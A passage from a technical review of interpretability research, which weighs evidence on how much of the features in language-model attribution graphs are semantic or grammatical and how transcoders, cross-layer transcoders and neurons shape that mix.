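The most detailed figures on what people keep from a graph come from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. In this work, Patel, Zhang and Hu had a language model, GPT-5 mini, do the grouping that people usually do by hand. They used graphs for Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders. GPT-5 mini first described each feature from five activating excerpts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. It then grouped the descriptions in three steps:

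1. It proposed supernodes for the 50 most influential features, and could leave features ungrouped.
2. It went through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigned each to a supernode or left it ungrouped. It could create a new supernode, but the instructions described this as rare.
3. It merged, renamed or dissolved supernodes and moved features that seemed to be in the wrong one.

Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had already grouped for the circuit-tracer library. They kept the nodes with the top 70% of the influence, which leaves about 585 features in a graph. The last column of the table divides their averages by the number of features considered:

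| Grouping | Features considered | Features grouped | Supernodes | Share grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people | about 585 | 33.7 | 6.6 | 6% |
| Pipeline, top 50 | 50 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 54% |
| Pipeline, top 100 | 100 | 48.5 | 7.1 | 49% |
| Pipeline, top 200 | 200 | 88.5 | 8.1 | 44% |
| Pipeline, all features | about 585 | 207.5 | 8.3 | 35% |
| Pipeline, all features, without the third step | about 585 | 250.1 | 11.1 | 43% |

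People grouped about one feature in seventeen. The full pipeline grouped six times as many but added fewer than two supernodes. Most of the extra features joined the same kinds of supernode that the top 50 had already produced. A feature that people left out of a diagram may therefore be another feature for Texas or basketball rather than one for grammar.

The pipeline grouped 54% of the top 50 features and 35% of all features. This drop is the best available sign that features related to the prompt's meaning are more common among influential features than in the graph as a whole. The procedure may account for part of it, though, because the instructions for the second step describe the remaining features as rarely adding new concepts and tell the model to use an existing supernode or none.

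The pipeline's supernodes also scored well on tests of interpretability. In one test, a language model had to pick a supernode's member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 93.4% of the time for the full pipeline and 66.6% for the human groups, compared with 10% for guessing. This test favours the pipeline for two reasons. The pipeline had grouped features by the same descriptions, whereas people can also use the arrows and the rest of the graph. The nine wrong options also came from ungrouped features in the same graph, and people had left so many features ungrouped that some wrong options probably fitted their supernodes too. When the language model instead had to pick out text that activates a supernode's features, the scores were nearly equal, at 83.2% for the pipeline and 81.8% for the human groups.

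### Why "ungrouped" doesn't mean "non-semantic"

If every grouped feature were semantic and every ungrouped one non-semantic, the pipeline's figures would give a non-semantic share of about 65%. The instructions give this assumption some support because they explicitly exclude grammar. A line marked as a hard rule reads "do NOT create groups for grammatical or structural patterns under any circumstances". The patterns listed after it include prepositions, copulas (forms of "to be" that link a subject to a description), capitalization, sentence framing and fragments of words. The third step has a "GRAMMAR KILL" rule that dissolves any such supernode that remains.

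But the instructions also leave out many semantic features. Any feature that is weak, isolated or unrelated to the prompt and the answer should remain ungrouped, whatever its topic. For example, a cooking feature active in a graph about Texas would be semantic but ungrouped. Such features make the 65% too high.

Other instructions let non-semantic features into the supernodes. The pipeline should put a borderline feature in a plausible existing supernode rather than leave it out. It may also create supernodes for a type of next token, such as "say a color", and it can add a detector for the word "capital" to a supernode about capitals. These features make the 65% too low.

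The ungrouped share is therefore at best a loose upper bound on the non-semantic share. This is difficult to check from the feature descriptions, because the instructions for writing them discourage terms such as "copula", "syntactic" and "prepositional phrase". Searching the descriptions for grammatical terms would miss many grammatical features.

The mix of prompts also makes the average harder to interpret. Of the 15 prompts, eight are about facts, translations or seasons, including three versions of the question about Michael Jordan's sport. Four test grammar, such as "The keys on the cabinet", two are additions and one asks for an acronym. The general instructions allow grammatical supernodes when the prompt is about grammar, but the hard rule forbids them. The pipeline could therefore leave out the features that matter most on the grammar prompts. A separate figure for each type of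 prompt would be more informative than the average of 207.5.

Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline on 100 prompts about a single task, naming the capital of the state or country that contains a given place, and kept only the top 40% of the influence. This threshold removed every structural feature from the invented ten-feature graph. The graphs for the capital prompts had 44.6 features on average, of which the pipeline grouped 26.8 and left 17.8 (40%) ungrouped, so ungrouped features are not confined to the low end of the influence ranking.

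The semantic features in these graphs affect the answer. In 97 of the 100 graphs, the pipeline found a supernode for the unstated state or country, such as Texas in the Dallas prompt. Suppressing that supernode lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it. Two of the other three graphs had features for the state or country that the pipeline failed to group.

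The share grouped also depends on whether the graph uses transcoder features or MLP neurons. With neurons, it was only 21.6% on the same prompts.

### Direct counts of feature types

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a count of all the semantic and non-semantic features in a set of attribution graphs, broken down by task and layer. The functional roles that Birardi and Paulo assign don't match this distinction. Three other counts come close, but none does all of this.

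One is about arithmetic. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts with two- and three-digit numbers, then had a language model sort the names of the 1,885 supernodes:

| What the name describes | Supernodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Surface tokens, such as "plus sign" or a certain digit | 1,228 | 65% |
| Numbers in general as the next token | 542 | 29% |
| A step of the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
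| Something else | 103 | 5% |

Judging by their names, 94% of these supernodes describe the tokens in the prompt or the type of token expected next, so almost all would count as non-semantic. This is further evidence that a grouped feature need not be semantic. However, the percentage counts each supernode equally, whether it contains two features or fifty, and excludes everything the pipeline left ungrouped.

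The names probably leave out some of what the features do. Earlier work found that language models add numbers along two paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues conclude that their labels are too coarse to show this structure. For example, a feature named "digit tokens" might respond only to certain pairs of digits, which would make it part of the calculation. Yet the arithmetic supernodes did well on the same interpretability tests, with 87% for finding the right feature. A high score shows that the members of a supernode have similar descriptions, but not that the name identifies what they do in the circuit.

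Another count covers features that a model gained when it learned to reason at length. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version fine-tuned on reasoning text from the DeepSeek-R1 model. At each layer, they trained a small transcoder to reproduce the difference between the two models' MLPs. A language model then sorted 7,000 of its features, 250 from each layer, according to the text that activates them:

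| Type | Share |
|---|---|
| General language: punctuation, generic terms, common next words | about 48% |
| Technical content in mathematics, science or code | 37% |
| Behaviour typical of reasoning models | 8.6% |

The general-language features resemble what this report calls non-semantic features, although a feature for a generic term can be semantic. They are the largest class, but the study sampled features from a whole dictionary rather than from attribution graphs. A dictionary count gives equal weight to a feature that matters on every prompt and one that is rarely active. This dictionary also covers only what fine-tuning changed, so it omits features the base model already used for grammar and punctuation.

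The same study shows that a small share of features can have a large effect. Hu and colleagues used attribution graphs to identify about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the dictionary, behind hesitation words such as "wait". Removing these features from the transcoders cut the length of the model's responses by more than half, without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

The only broad count by layer concerns a different property. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how many features in attribution graphs closely match a single MLP neuron, using transcoders for several Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the last third of the layers, at least 40% of features closely matched a single neuron for every transcoder except one, which had about 38%. In early layers, the share never exceeded 33%, and it fell with stricter pruning. For Gemma 3 4B, the late-layer share stayed between 56% and 61% whether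 the graph kept 10 or 100 features per token.

A feature that matches a neuron can be semantic or non-semantic, so these figures don't measure the proportion of each. But they show that counting features by layer and pruning level is practical. Repeating the count with reliable labels would show whether non-semantic features dominate, and at which layers.

### Indirect evidence on labels and layers

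Two studies outside attribution graphs bear on what such a count might find. Neither measures the make-up of a circuit.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, sorted SAE features from the residual streams of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B into five classes:

| Class | Example or criterion |
|---|---|
| Semantic | fires on "terrified of the dark" |
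| Syntactic | fires on "the man who came" |
| Lexical | responds to particular words |
| Prediction | activity follows the model's uncertainty about the next token |
| Other | no clear interpretation |

GPT-4 assigned the classes, and two graduate students in computational linguistics checked 500 features per layer. There was disagreement on 14% of the labels, and the students reclassified 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic. Agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.58 for the "other" class.

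Guo and colleagues mention about 6,700 semantic features in one of their analyses. That would be 41% of a GPT-2 XL dictionary (16,384 features) or 20% of a Llama dictionary (32,768 features). Semantic features would be a minority of either dictionary, but these percentages again don't measure their share of a circuit.

The error rates are more useful here than the shares. A few wrong labels hardly affect a count of thousands of features, but they can change the result for one graph, especially when features are weighted by influence. Suppose that one of the three semantic features in the invented ten-feature graph is really a word detector. Correcting its label raises the structural share from 70% to 80% by count and from 32% to 55% by influence, so structural features now dominate by influence too. A person should therefore check the labels of the most influential features before reporting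 a share by influence.

Guo and colleagues' main result is that semantic features alone gave 94% of the best accuracy in predicting the brain activity of people listening to stories. This doesn't show that semantic features dominate the model's computation, because a feature can track the meaning of a story without having much effect on the model's prediction of the next token.

The evidence on layers comes from *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026), which mainly studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. The study used about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". It also paired sentences with paraphrases, which have the same meaning but often a different structure.

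To test whether a layer represents what the pairs share, they put one sentence from each pair in set $A$ and its partner in set $B$. For each sentence, they found its nearest neighbour within its own set, then checked how close the partners of those two sentences are in the other set. With $N$ pairs, and $r_{ij}$ for the rank of sentence $j$ among the neighbours of sentence $i$, the similarity of the two sets is

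$$1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} + \sum_{i,j:\,r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right)$$

If the sets have nothing in common, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the similarity is 0. If the nearest neighbours always match, the similarity is close to 1. With 2,000 pairs, a similarity of 0.7 means a nearest neighbour in one set ranks about 300th on average in the other.

When Acevedo and colleagues represented each sentence by its last six tokens in order, pairs with the same structure had a similarity above 0.7 in every layer. When they averaged the tokens, which discards word order, the similarity was still above 0.4 in every layer. For paraphrases, similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B, showed the same pattern.

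Syntax outweighs semantics in early layers mainly because semantics is still weak there. Syntax doesn't fade in the middle layers, so many semantic features there wouldn't mean that the model had stopped representing grammar.

Acevedo and colleagues also tested how separate syntactic and semantic information are. They estimated the syntactic part of a sentence's vector by averaging the vectors of sentences with the same structure, and the semantic part by averaging the vectors of its translations into six languages. Removing the semantic part had no significant effect on the similarity between sentences with the same structure, but removing the syntactic part had a stronger effect on the similarity between paraphrases. Some information about a sentence's meaning therefore overlaps with information about its form, which may be one reason some features are hard to label simply.

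These results are about whole sentences rather than features. Like results from residual-stream SAEs, they show what information is present at a layer but not whether the MLP there responds to it.

The profile fits the change with depth that Sun and colleagues found in dense SAE features. If transcoder features follow the same pattern, the non-semantic share of a graph should be lowest in the middle layers. It should be higher in the early layers, where features detect tokens and word classes, and in the last layers, where many features promote a type of token or a spelling. On factual prompts, late semantic features such as "say Austin" would weaken this pattern.

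## How much of the mix is produced by the tools?

The mix of features in a graph depends on the model, but also on the prompts researchers choose, the dictionary they train and how much of the computation that dictionary misses. Changing the last three one at a time shows which kinds of feature come from the model.

### Which predictions get a graph

Most next-token predictions are routine, such as a comma after a clause or the last fragment of a long word, and researchers tend to leave them out. When Ameisen and colleagues measured how often their replacement model agreed with the original, they filtered out "boring" tokens by keeping only those the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B and used a stricter filter to pick 100 prompts for attribution graphs. The model had to predict the next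 token correctly with a probability below about 82%, and that token had to make up less than one in 10,000 of the training corpus and not appear earlier in the prompt.

The frequency rule alone excludes commas, full stops and common function words from the tokens to be explained, and features for syntax and punctuation should matter most for those tokens. Suppose 60% of next tokens are function words or punctuation, and non-semantic features have 80% of the influence in their graphs but 40% in graphs for content words. The average over ordinary text is then 64%, but a filter that keeps only content words lowers it to 40%. These filters make sense for testing a dictionary on hard cases, but they are a poor basis for estimating what a model does most of the time.

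Case studies select prompts differently, often using facts that the model knows well. In *ADAG*, where Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, so an 80% limit would have excluded the field's best-known example. Neither the filtered prompts nor the famous ones are a random sample of what a model predicts. The choice of task can also affect the mix more than any filter. Patel and colleagues' supernodes were almost all non-semantic for addition, but usually included the right state or country for capitals.

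### What the sparsity penalty favours

A CLT's training loss includes a penalty on active features, which Ameisen and colleagues write as

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is a feature's activation, $\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert$ is the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh function flattens as it approaches 1, so each strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$, no matter how strong its activation is. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features.

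Under such a count, a feature active on 30% of tokens incurs 3,000 times the penalty of one active on 0.01%, so it must reduce the reconstruction error by far more to be worth including. The model contains dense signals, as Sun and colleagues showed for the residual stream, but training pushes the dictionary to split them into sparser features or leave them in the error.

The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting. Suppose one feature fires on every full stop. If ten narrower features replace it, each for a different kind of sentence ending, every full stop still activates one feature, so the penalty stays the same. The reconstruction improves because each of the ten can have its own decoder vector. Only the size of the dictionary limits splitting, which may be why published lists contain so many near-identical features for full stops. Splitting inflates a count over the whole dictionary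 more than a count over one graph, since a given full stop may activate only one of the ten. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski report that splitting did not appear in their own transcoders by default.

Arithmetic shows a different kind of distortion. Earlier work found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. A simplified version puts the last digits on a circle, 36 degrees apart, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180, the position of 5. This matches the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15. Two coordinates can describe every point on the circle, but both are non-zero for almost every digit, so they would be dense features. A sparse dictionary can instead use many features that each cover a small part of the circle.

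In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs for addition don't seem to recover the helix. The graphs contain "lookup table features" for particular combinations of inputs. They say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, because the training objective preserves information but not geometry. A general operation then appears as many narrow, non-semantic features. Tracing a single prompt makes this worse, because the graph shows how the model computes 57 + 39 but not how it adds in general.

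Some of the structure in transcoders comes from the model itself. Previous research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, whose activity rises and falls periodically as the numbers increase. Shabalin and Piotrowski found similar structure in three public transcoders, mostly in features that closely match those neurons. Removing these features' contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The transcoders also had a weaker set of arithmetic features that matched the neurons less well, which Shabalin and Piotrowski consider an artifact of training.

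### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

A CLT can also distort a circuit by showing too few steps. Lange and colleagues argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (LessWrong, 2026) that the training loss favours such explanations. If a model uses A to compute B and then uses B to compute C, a CLT can show A leading directly to both B and C.

The penalty can be lower for one feature that contributes to two layers than for two features that contribute to one layer each. Take $\lambda = 1$, $c\,a = 1$ and decoder vectors of length 1. Two features in different layers, each contributing to one layer, have a total penalty of tanh(1) + tanh(1) = 1.52. A single early feature that contributes to both layers has a combined decoder length of √2 and a penalty of only tanh(1.41) = 0.89. If the single feature reconstructs the outputs equally well, training favors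 it, even when the model really works in two steps. A per-layer transcoder can't lower its penalty this way because its features contribute to only one layer.

Lange and colleagues tested this on a small network whose weights they set by hand. It takes four true-or-false inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and computes whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. The first layer checks each pair, and the second layer combines the results. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table from inputs to answers. The per-layer transcoders were just as accurate, but their second-layer features responded to the intermediate results, as in the real network.

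We don't know the correct circuits in language models, so the evidence there is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained both cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top logit came from the first two layers, while the contribution from the per-layer transcoders grew steadily with depth.

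The main example concerns a non-semantic feature. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer graph has one group of features that promotes forms of the word "sell" and another that fires in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The second group activated as expected on 11 of 20 new prompts with verb lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing this group changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence the model could not have memorised.

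Lange and colleagues found that the CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb group. It linked the "sell" features mainly to first- and second-layer features that either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. Both graphs contain many non-semantic features, so the overall share of such features might hardly differ. But the per-layer graph suggests that the model applies general grammar and adds a correction for the memorised text, while the CLT graph suggests pure memorisation.

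One reader of the post wanted to see inputs on which the tiny network and its CLT give different outputs, since an explanation that always predicts the right output may be good enough. The reply was that two different methods can give the same answers, such as multiplying by repeated addition and by the method taught in school. Another reader thought the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed this feature. Lange and colleagues answered that the loss makes such omissions systematic, but they also accept that the model may be memorising, in which case the per-layer transcoders have invented the extra structure.

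One reader reported trying a proposed fix that penalises each layer's decoder vector separately, which should remove the discount for contributing to many layers. On Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers. Either the discount isn't the main cause of the concentration in early layers, or this fix is too weak to remove the discount.

Other results partly support the argument. When Zhuo and colleagues let a CLT divide a fixed number of active features among 36 layers, the layers averaged 10 per token, but the third received 13.8 and the last only 0.9. The third layer was easy to reconstruct, so difficulty doesn't explain its large share, and they refer to the same argument about decoders. But the middle layers also received many features, so the concentration was less extreme than in GPT-2. In two public CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that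 the more a feature used its cross-layer decoders, the less it resembled any neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93), though they call this analysis preliminary.

The usual quality scores can't show how much of the mix the tools produce. Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters. But a lookup table that reconstructs every output perfectly would get the highest score, because it leaves no error. Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses a one-layer model of the absolute-value function to study how a transcoder can match a model's outputs while using a different mechanism.

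### Circuits made of neurons

The most drastic change of tool is to use the model's own neurons instead of training a dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons had looked worse than dictionary features partly because of how they were compared. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Using individual neurons' activations made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

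They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". They scored each circuit by setting everything outside it to average activations and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right verb form remained. About 200 neurons recovered nearly all of that preference. Many neurons in a larger circuit of 500 had descriptions related to number, tense and agreement. Neurons active on the subject and the following preposition mostly represented whether the subject was singular or plural, and late-layer neurons active just before the verb represented the verb form to produce.

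These non-semantic units match the kind of grammatical feature that Hanna and colleagues found with transcoders in Gemma-2-2B, so this kind of feature is not an artifact of transcoders. However, the test favours such units because it measures the difference between two forms of the same verb, and topic has little effect on that difference.

The Dallas question gives a similar result for semantic units. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These formed six groups:

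| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| "capital" | 6 |
| "state" | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| "say a capital" | 4 |
| "say Austin" | 3 |

The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found with a CLT in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a different model. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the top prediction. But a match among 23 selected neurons is weak evidence about the other 234. Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand. Some of the 23 have labels that don't fit their group. One "say Austin" neuron is described as responding to words that end in "un", and one of the Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston.

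The share of units that fit into such groups depends on the basis. In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, the share of transcoder features grouped was almost three times the share of neurons grouped. This could mean that neuron circuits contain more non-semantic units, or that neurons have vaguer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to group.

There is evidence for the second explanation. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose note that SAE features had scored much better than neurons on auto-interpretation, even when only the most active neurons counted. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as consistent as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones are much less consistent. A neuron's role can therefore be clear when it is highly active and unclear otherwise.

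### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also asked what a transcoder adds to the neurons it replaces. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. About two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary for the 1B model and 37.1% for the 27B model. Their share of all feature activations was far higher, at 57.9% and 82.8%. (The dictionaries were all the same size, while larger models have more neurons to copy, which helps to explain the increase.)

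These features were also the most reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights, then counted the features in one that had a close match in the other:

| Features in the dictionary | Features with a match | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
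| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

In all but the largest dictionary, most of the matched features were neuron features. A dictionary about 30 times larger had only slightly more than twice as many matches, so most of the added features depended on the starting weights. Many of the unmatched features had also moved little from those weights during training. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions instead, the share of features resembling a neuron (with a cosine above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss. Two dictionaries can therefore describe the same layer about equally well with very different features.

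Another test compared how the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder scored about 0.3, and so did the neuron features alone. All the other features together scored about 0.05.

This suggests that a late-layer feature is more trustworthy if it matches a neuron, but it doesn't show that the other features are meaningless. The reproducibility figures come from transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many features that don't match a neuron did recur in transcoders that use JumpReLU, the kind used in most public Gemma graphs. The test with small input changes doesn't measure the effect of switching a feature off. Two training runs could also produce different individual features with the same proportions of grammar, spelling and topic features,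 but nobody seems to have tested this.

Both semantic and non-semantic features change with the basis. When asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons in layer 22 that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder combines two to four neurons into a semantic feature specifically for red, which no single neuron provides.

Among non-semantic features, word-pair detectors show the tools' influence most clearly. As described earlier, they are common in some transcoders and almost absent among the neurons of ordinary models. Their frequency also depends on how the transcoder was trained. In 2.6% of cases, a standard transcoder for Qwen 3 4B had a feature that activated most strongly on the target phrase. The figure was 21.7% with a training objective that also makes smaller subsets of the dictionary reconstruct the output. A count of such features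 therefore reflects the training objective at least as much as the model.

### What error nodes can hide

Error nodes could contain both semantic and non-semantic features that the dictionary missed. A feature for a rare name does little to reduce the average reconstruction error, so a dictionary of limited size may leave it out, which makes the circuit look less semantic than it is. A feature for a dense signal, such as position or format, reduces the error on many tokens but incurs the sparsity penalty on all of them. It may also be left out, and the circuit then looks more semantic than it is.

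The CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B had replacement scores between 0.58 and 0.62, so about 40% of the influence from prompt to output passed through at least one error node. If half of the remaining 60% runs through semantic features, their share of the total could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how much of the influence through error nodes is semantic. A graph with this much error can't show whether semantic or non-semantic features dominate unless one kind accounts for a large majority of the influence that avoids error nodes.

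Reconstruction error also varies across layers. With an equal number of active features per layer, the CLT failed to reconstruct about 5% to 12% of the variance in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. If semantic features are most common in the middle layers, as the indirect evidence suggests, graphs probably understate their share. But unexplained variance doesn't measure influence, and the missing part of a layer may have a different mix of features from the part the dictionary captures.

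Doubling the number of features in the dictionary reduced the unexplained variance by only about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large.

Using neurons avoids this problem only if the graph includes all of them. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons, their graphs had error too. With 10 to 100 active units per token, these graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs built with Google's public transcoders for Gemma.

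### Small models and frontier models

Most of the published counts come from Gemma-2-2B, which is weak by current standards. Lindsey and colleagues found that the mechanisms in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the Dallas prompt, Gemma-2-2B activates features for Texas before those for "say Austin", but its graph also has shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. A model that relies more on associations between words may have more token detectors in its circuits and fewer features for intermediate concepts. But a larger model could have more features for format and instructions, so it is unclear which way the mix shifts with model size.

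Comparing the existing graphs wouldn't resolve this. The Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs use a very large CLT, while most of the Gemma graphs use much smaller per-layer transcoders. A difference between them could come from the model, the type of dictionary or its size.

Architecture may also matter. Many large open models are mixtures of experts, which divide their MLPs into many smaller networks and use only a few for each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, and for 20.1% of word pairs they found a neuron that was most active on the target phrase. In ordinary models, they found such a neuron for almost no pairs. Narrow detectors that seem to be produced by the dictionary in a small model may therefore be real neurons in a larger one.

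### Which findings hold across tools

| Finding | Tools compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate units for the kind of answer and for the place | CLT, per-layer transcoders, neurons | found with all three |
| Units for number and verb agreement | per-layer transcoders, neurons | found with both |
| Units for character position in a line | transcoders, neurons | found with both |
| Detectors for word pairs | several transcoders, neurons | depends on training and architecture |
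| General verb feature in the licence text | per-layer transcoders, CLT | found only with the first |
| Lookup-table features for sums | transcoders, neurons | partly a product of the dictionary |
| Share of units that fit a labelled group | per-layer transcoders, neurons | much lower with neurons |
| Non-semantic share by influence | none | not tested |
| Non-semantic share at each layer | none | not tested |

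The first three rows are good evidence that models contain both semantic and non-semantic units, whatever method researchers use to find them. They don't show how common each kind is, and no comparable result supports a particular proportion. Researchers have measured only one share with two tools, and the two results differed by a factor of almost three.

Gemma-2-2B would be a practical model for the missing comparison because public per-layer and cross-layer transcoders exist for it. Researchers could pick next tokens at random from ordinary text and build three graphs for each token, one with each kind of transcoder and one with the model's neurons. They could then label all the units by the same procedure and report the non-semantic share by count and by influence, with the error reported separately.

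## What happens when non-semantic features are changed?

Researchers can test whether particular non-semantic features matter, though nobody has measured what share of a circuit is non-semantic. They change the features while the model runs and check whether the output changes as the features' labels predict. In these experiments, features for clause boundaries and line endings had large, specific effects, as did neurons for grammatical number. The evidence on formatting is weaker.

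### Ablation, steering and constrained patching

Ablation removes a feature's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Zero suits sparse features, but neurons are rarely at zero, so the average suits them better. Steering sets a feature to a chosen value or multiplies its activation. Researchers can also copy activations from another prompt to avoid inventing a value. Friedman and Song could have done this with their edited facts.

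Changing a transcoder feature doesn't require replacing the MLP. If $z$ holds the feature activations and $z'$ the changed ones, the researcher adds

$$\Delta = W_{dec}(z' - z)$$

to the MLP's true output. Anything the transcoder failed to reconstruct stays in place.

A change to a feature spreads through the later layers. Constrained patching limits the spread by holding parts of the model at fixed values. Ameisen and colleagues fix the MLP outputs in the layers where they make the change, so its effects appear only after those layers. A stricter version freezes all other features. Suppose a feature for "accountant" raises the logit of "an" by 0.5 directly and by another 1.5 through a "say an" feature. Ablating the "accountant" feature lowers the logit by 2 if the other features can respond, but by only 0.5 if they are frozen.

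One objection to all these methods is that a model may use a structural feature in almost every sentence, so removing it could damage everything, including the behaviour under study. For example, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that ablating the first layer's MLP at the subject of a sentence was "globally destructive", so they left it out of their circuit for subject–verb agreement.

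One control is to change an equal number of random features, as Sun and colleagues did when they ablated dense features. The random features should be active at the same position and about equally strong. Otherwise, most of them will be inactive, and setting them to zero will have no effect.

Another control is to look for effects that damage to the model is unlikely to produce. Damage may bring the probabilities of "is" and "are" closer together, but it is unlikely to make the wrong verb form much more probable than the right one. Switching one specific prediction to another, or improving a prediction, is therefore better evidence of what a feature does than a loss of accuracy.

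### Ends of clauses

"After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, if "the bill" is what the politician signed, or with "was", if "the bill" is the subject of a new clause. Similarly, "The guitarist knew the song" could end there or continue with "was too long". Linguists call these garden-path sentences because readers often assume the wrong structure at first.

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied 24 sentences of each type in Pythia-70m, a very small open model. They used attribution to find the SAE features that most affected the choice between the two continuations, and found 65 for the politician type and 155 for the guitarist type. They labelled all of them by hand because they had found that language models annotate syntactic features poorly.

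Most of the features were in early layers and each detected a single word. Some of these affected the choice between the two structures even though their word, such as "the", should favor neither. Later layers had syntactic features, including one that fires wherever a subordinate clause could end and others that fire on objects or on the subjects of embedded clauses.

Hanna and Mueller then changed groups of these features to reverse the model's usual preference:

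| Fragment | Usual preference | Set to 2.0 | Set to 0 | New preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "After the politician signed the bill" | comma | subject features on "bill", clause-end features on "signed" | object and clause-end features on "bill" | "was" |
| "The guitarist knew the song" | "was" | object features on "song" | subject features on "song", features for verbs that introduce a clause | full stop |

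Changing the same number of random features had no effect. This control is weaker if the random features came from the whole dictionary, since most would already have been zero. But the main result is still hard to explain as damage to the model, because opposite changes to the subject and object features moved the two predictions in opposite directions.

The features are only part of the mechanism. A score of 1 would mean the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference, but the two circuits scored 3.48 and 0.20. Getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features.

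Syntactic features can also affect one prediction but barely affect a related one. Hanna and Mueller gave Gemma-2-2B complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled", followed by questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" The correct answer is no, because the boy was fed. The model answered 71% of the questions correctly for one sentence type and 83% for the other.

However, the circuits for these answers shared almost no features with the circuits for continuing the sentences, and changing the syntactic features had little effect on accuracy. Many of the most important features promoted "Yes" or "No". The "Yes" features often fired on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course". These features are also non-semantic, but they concern the type of answer rather than the structure of the sentence.

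### Subject–verb agreement

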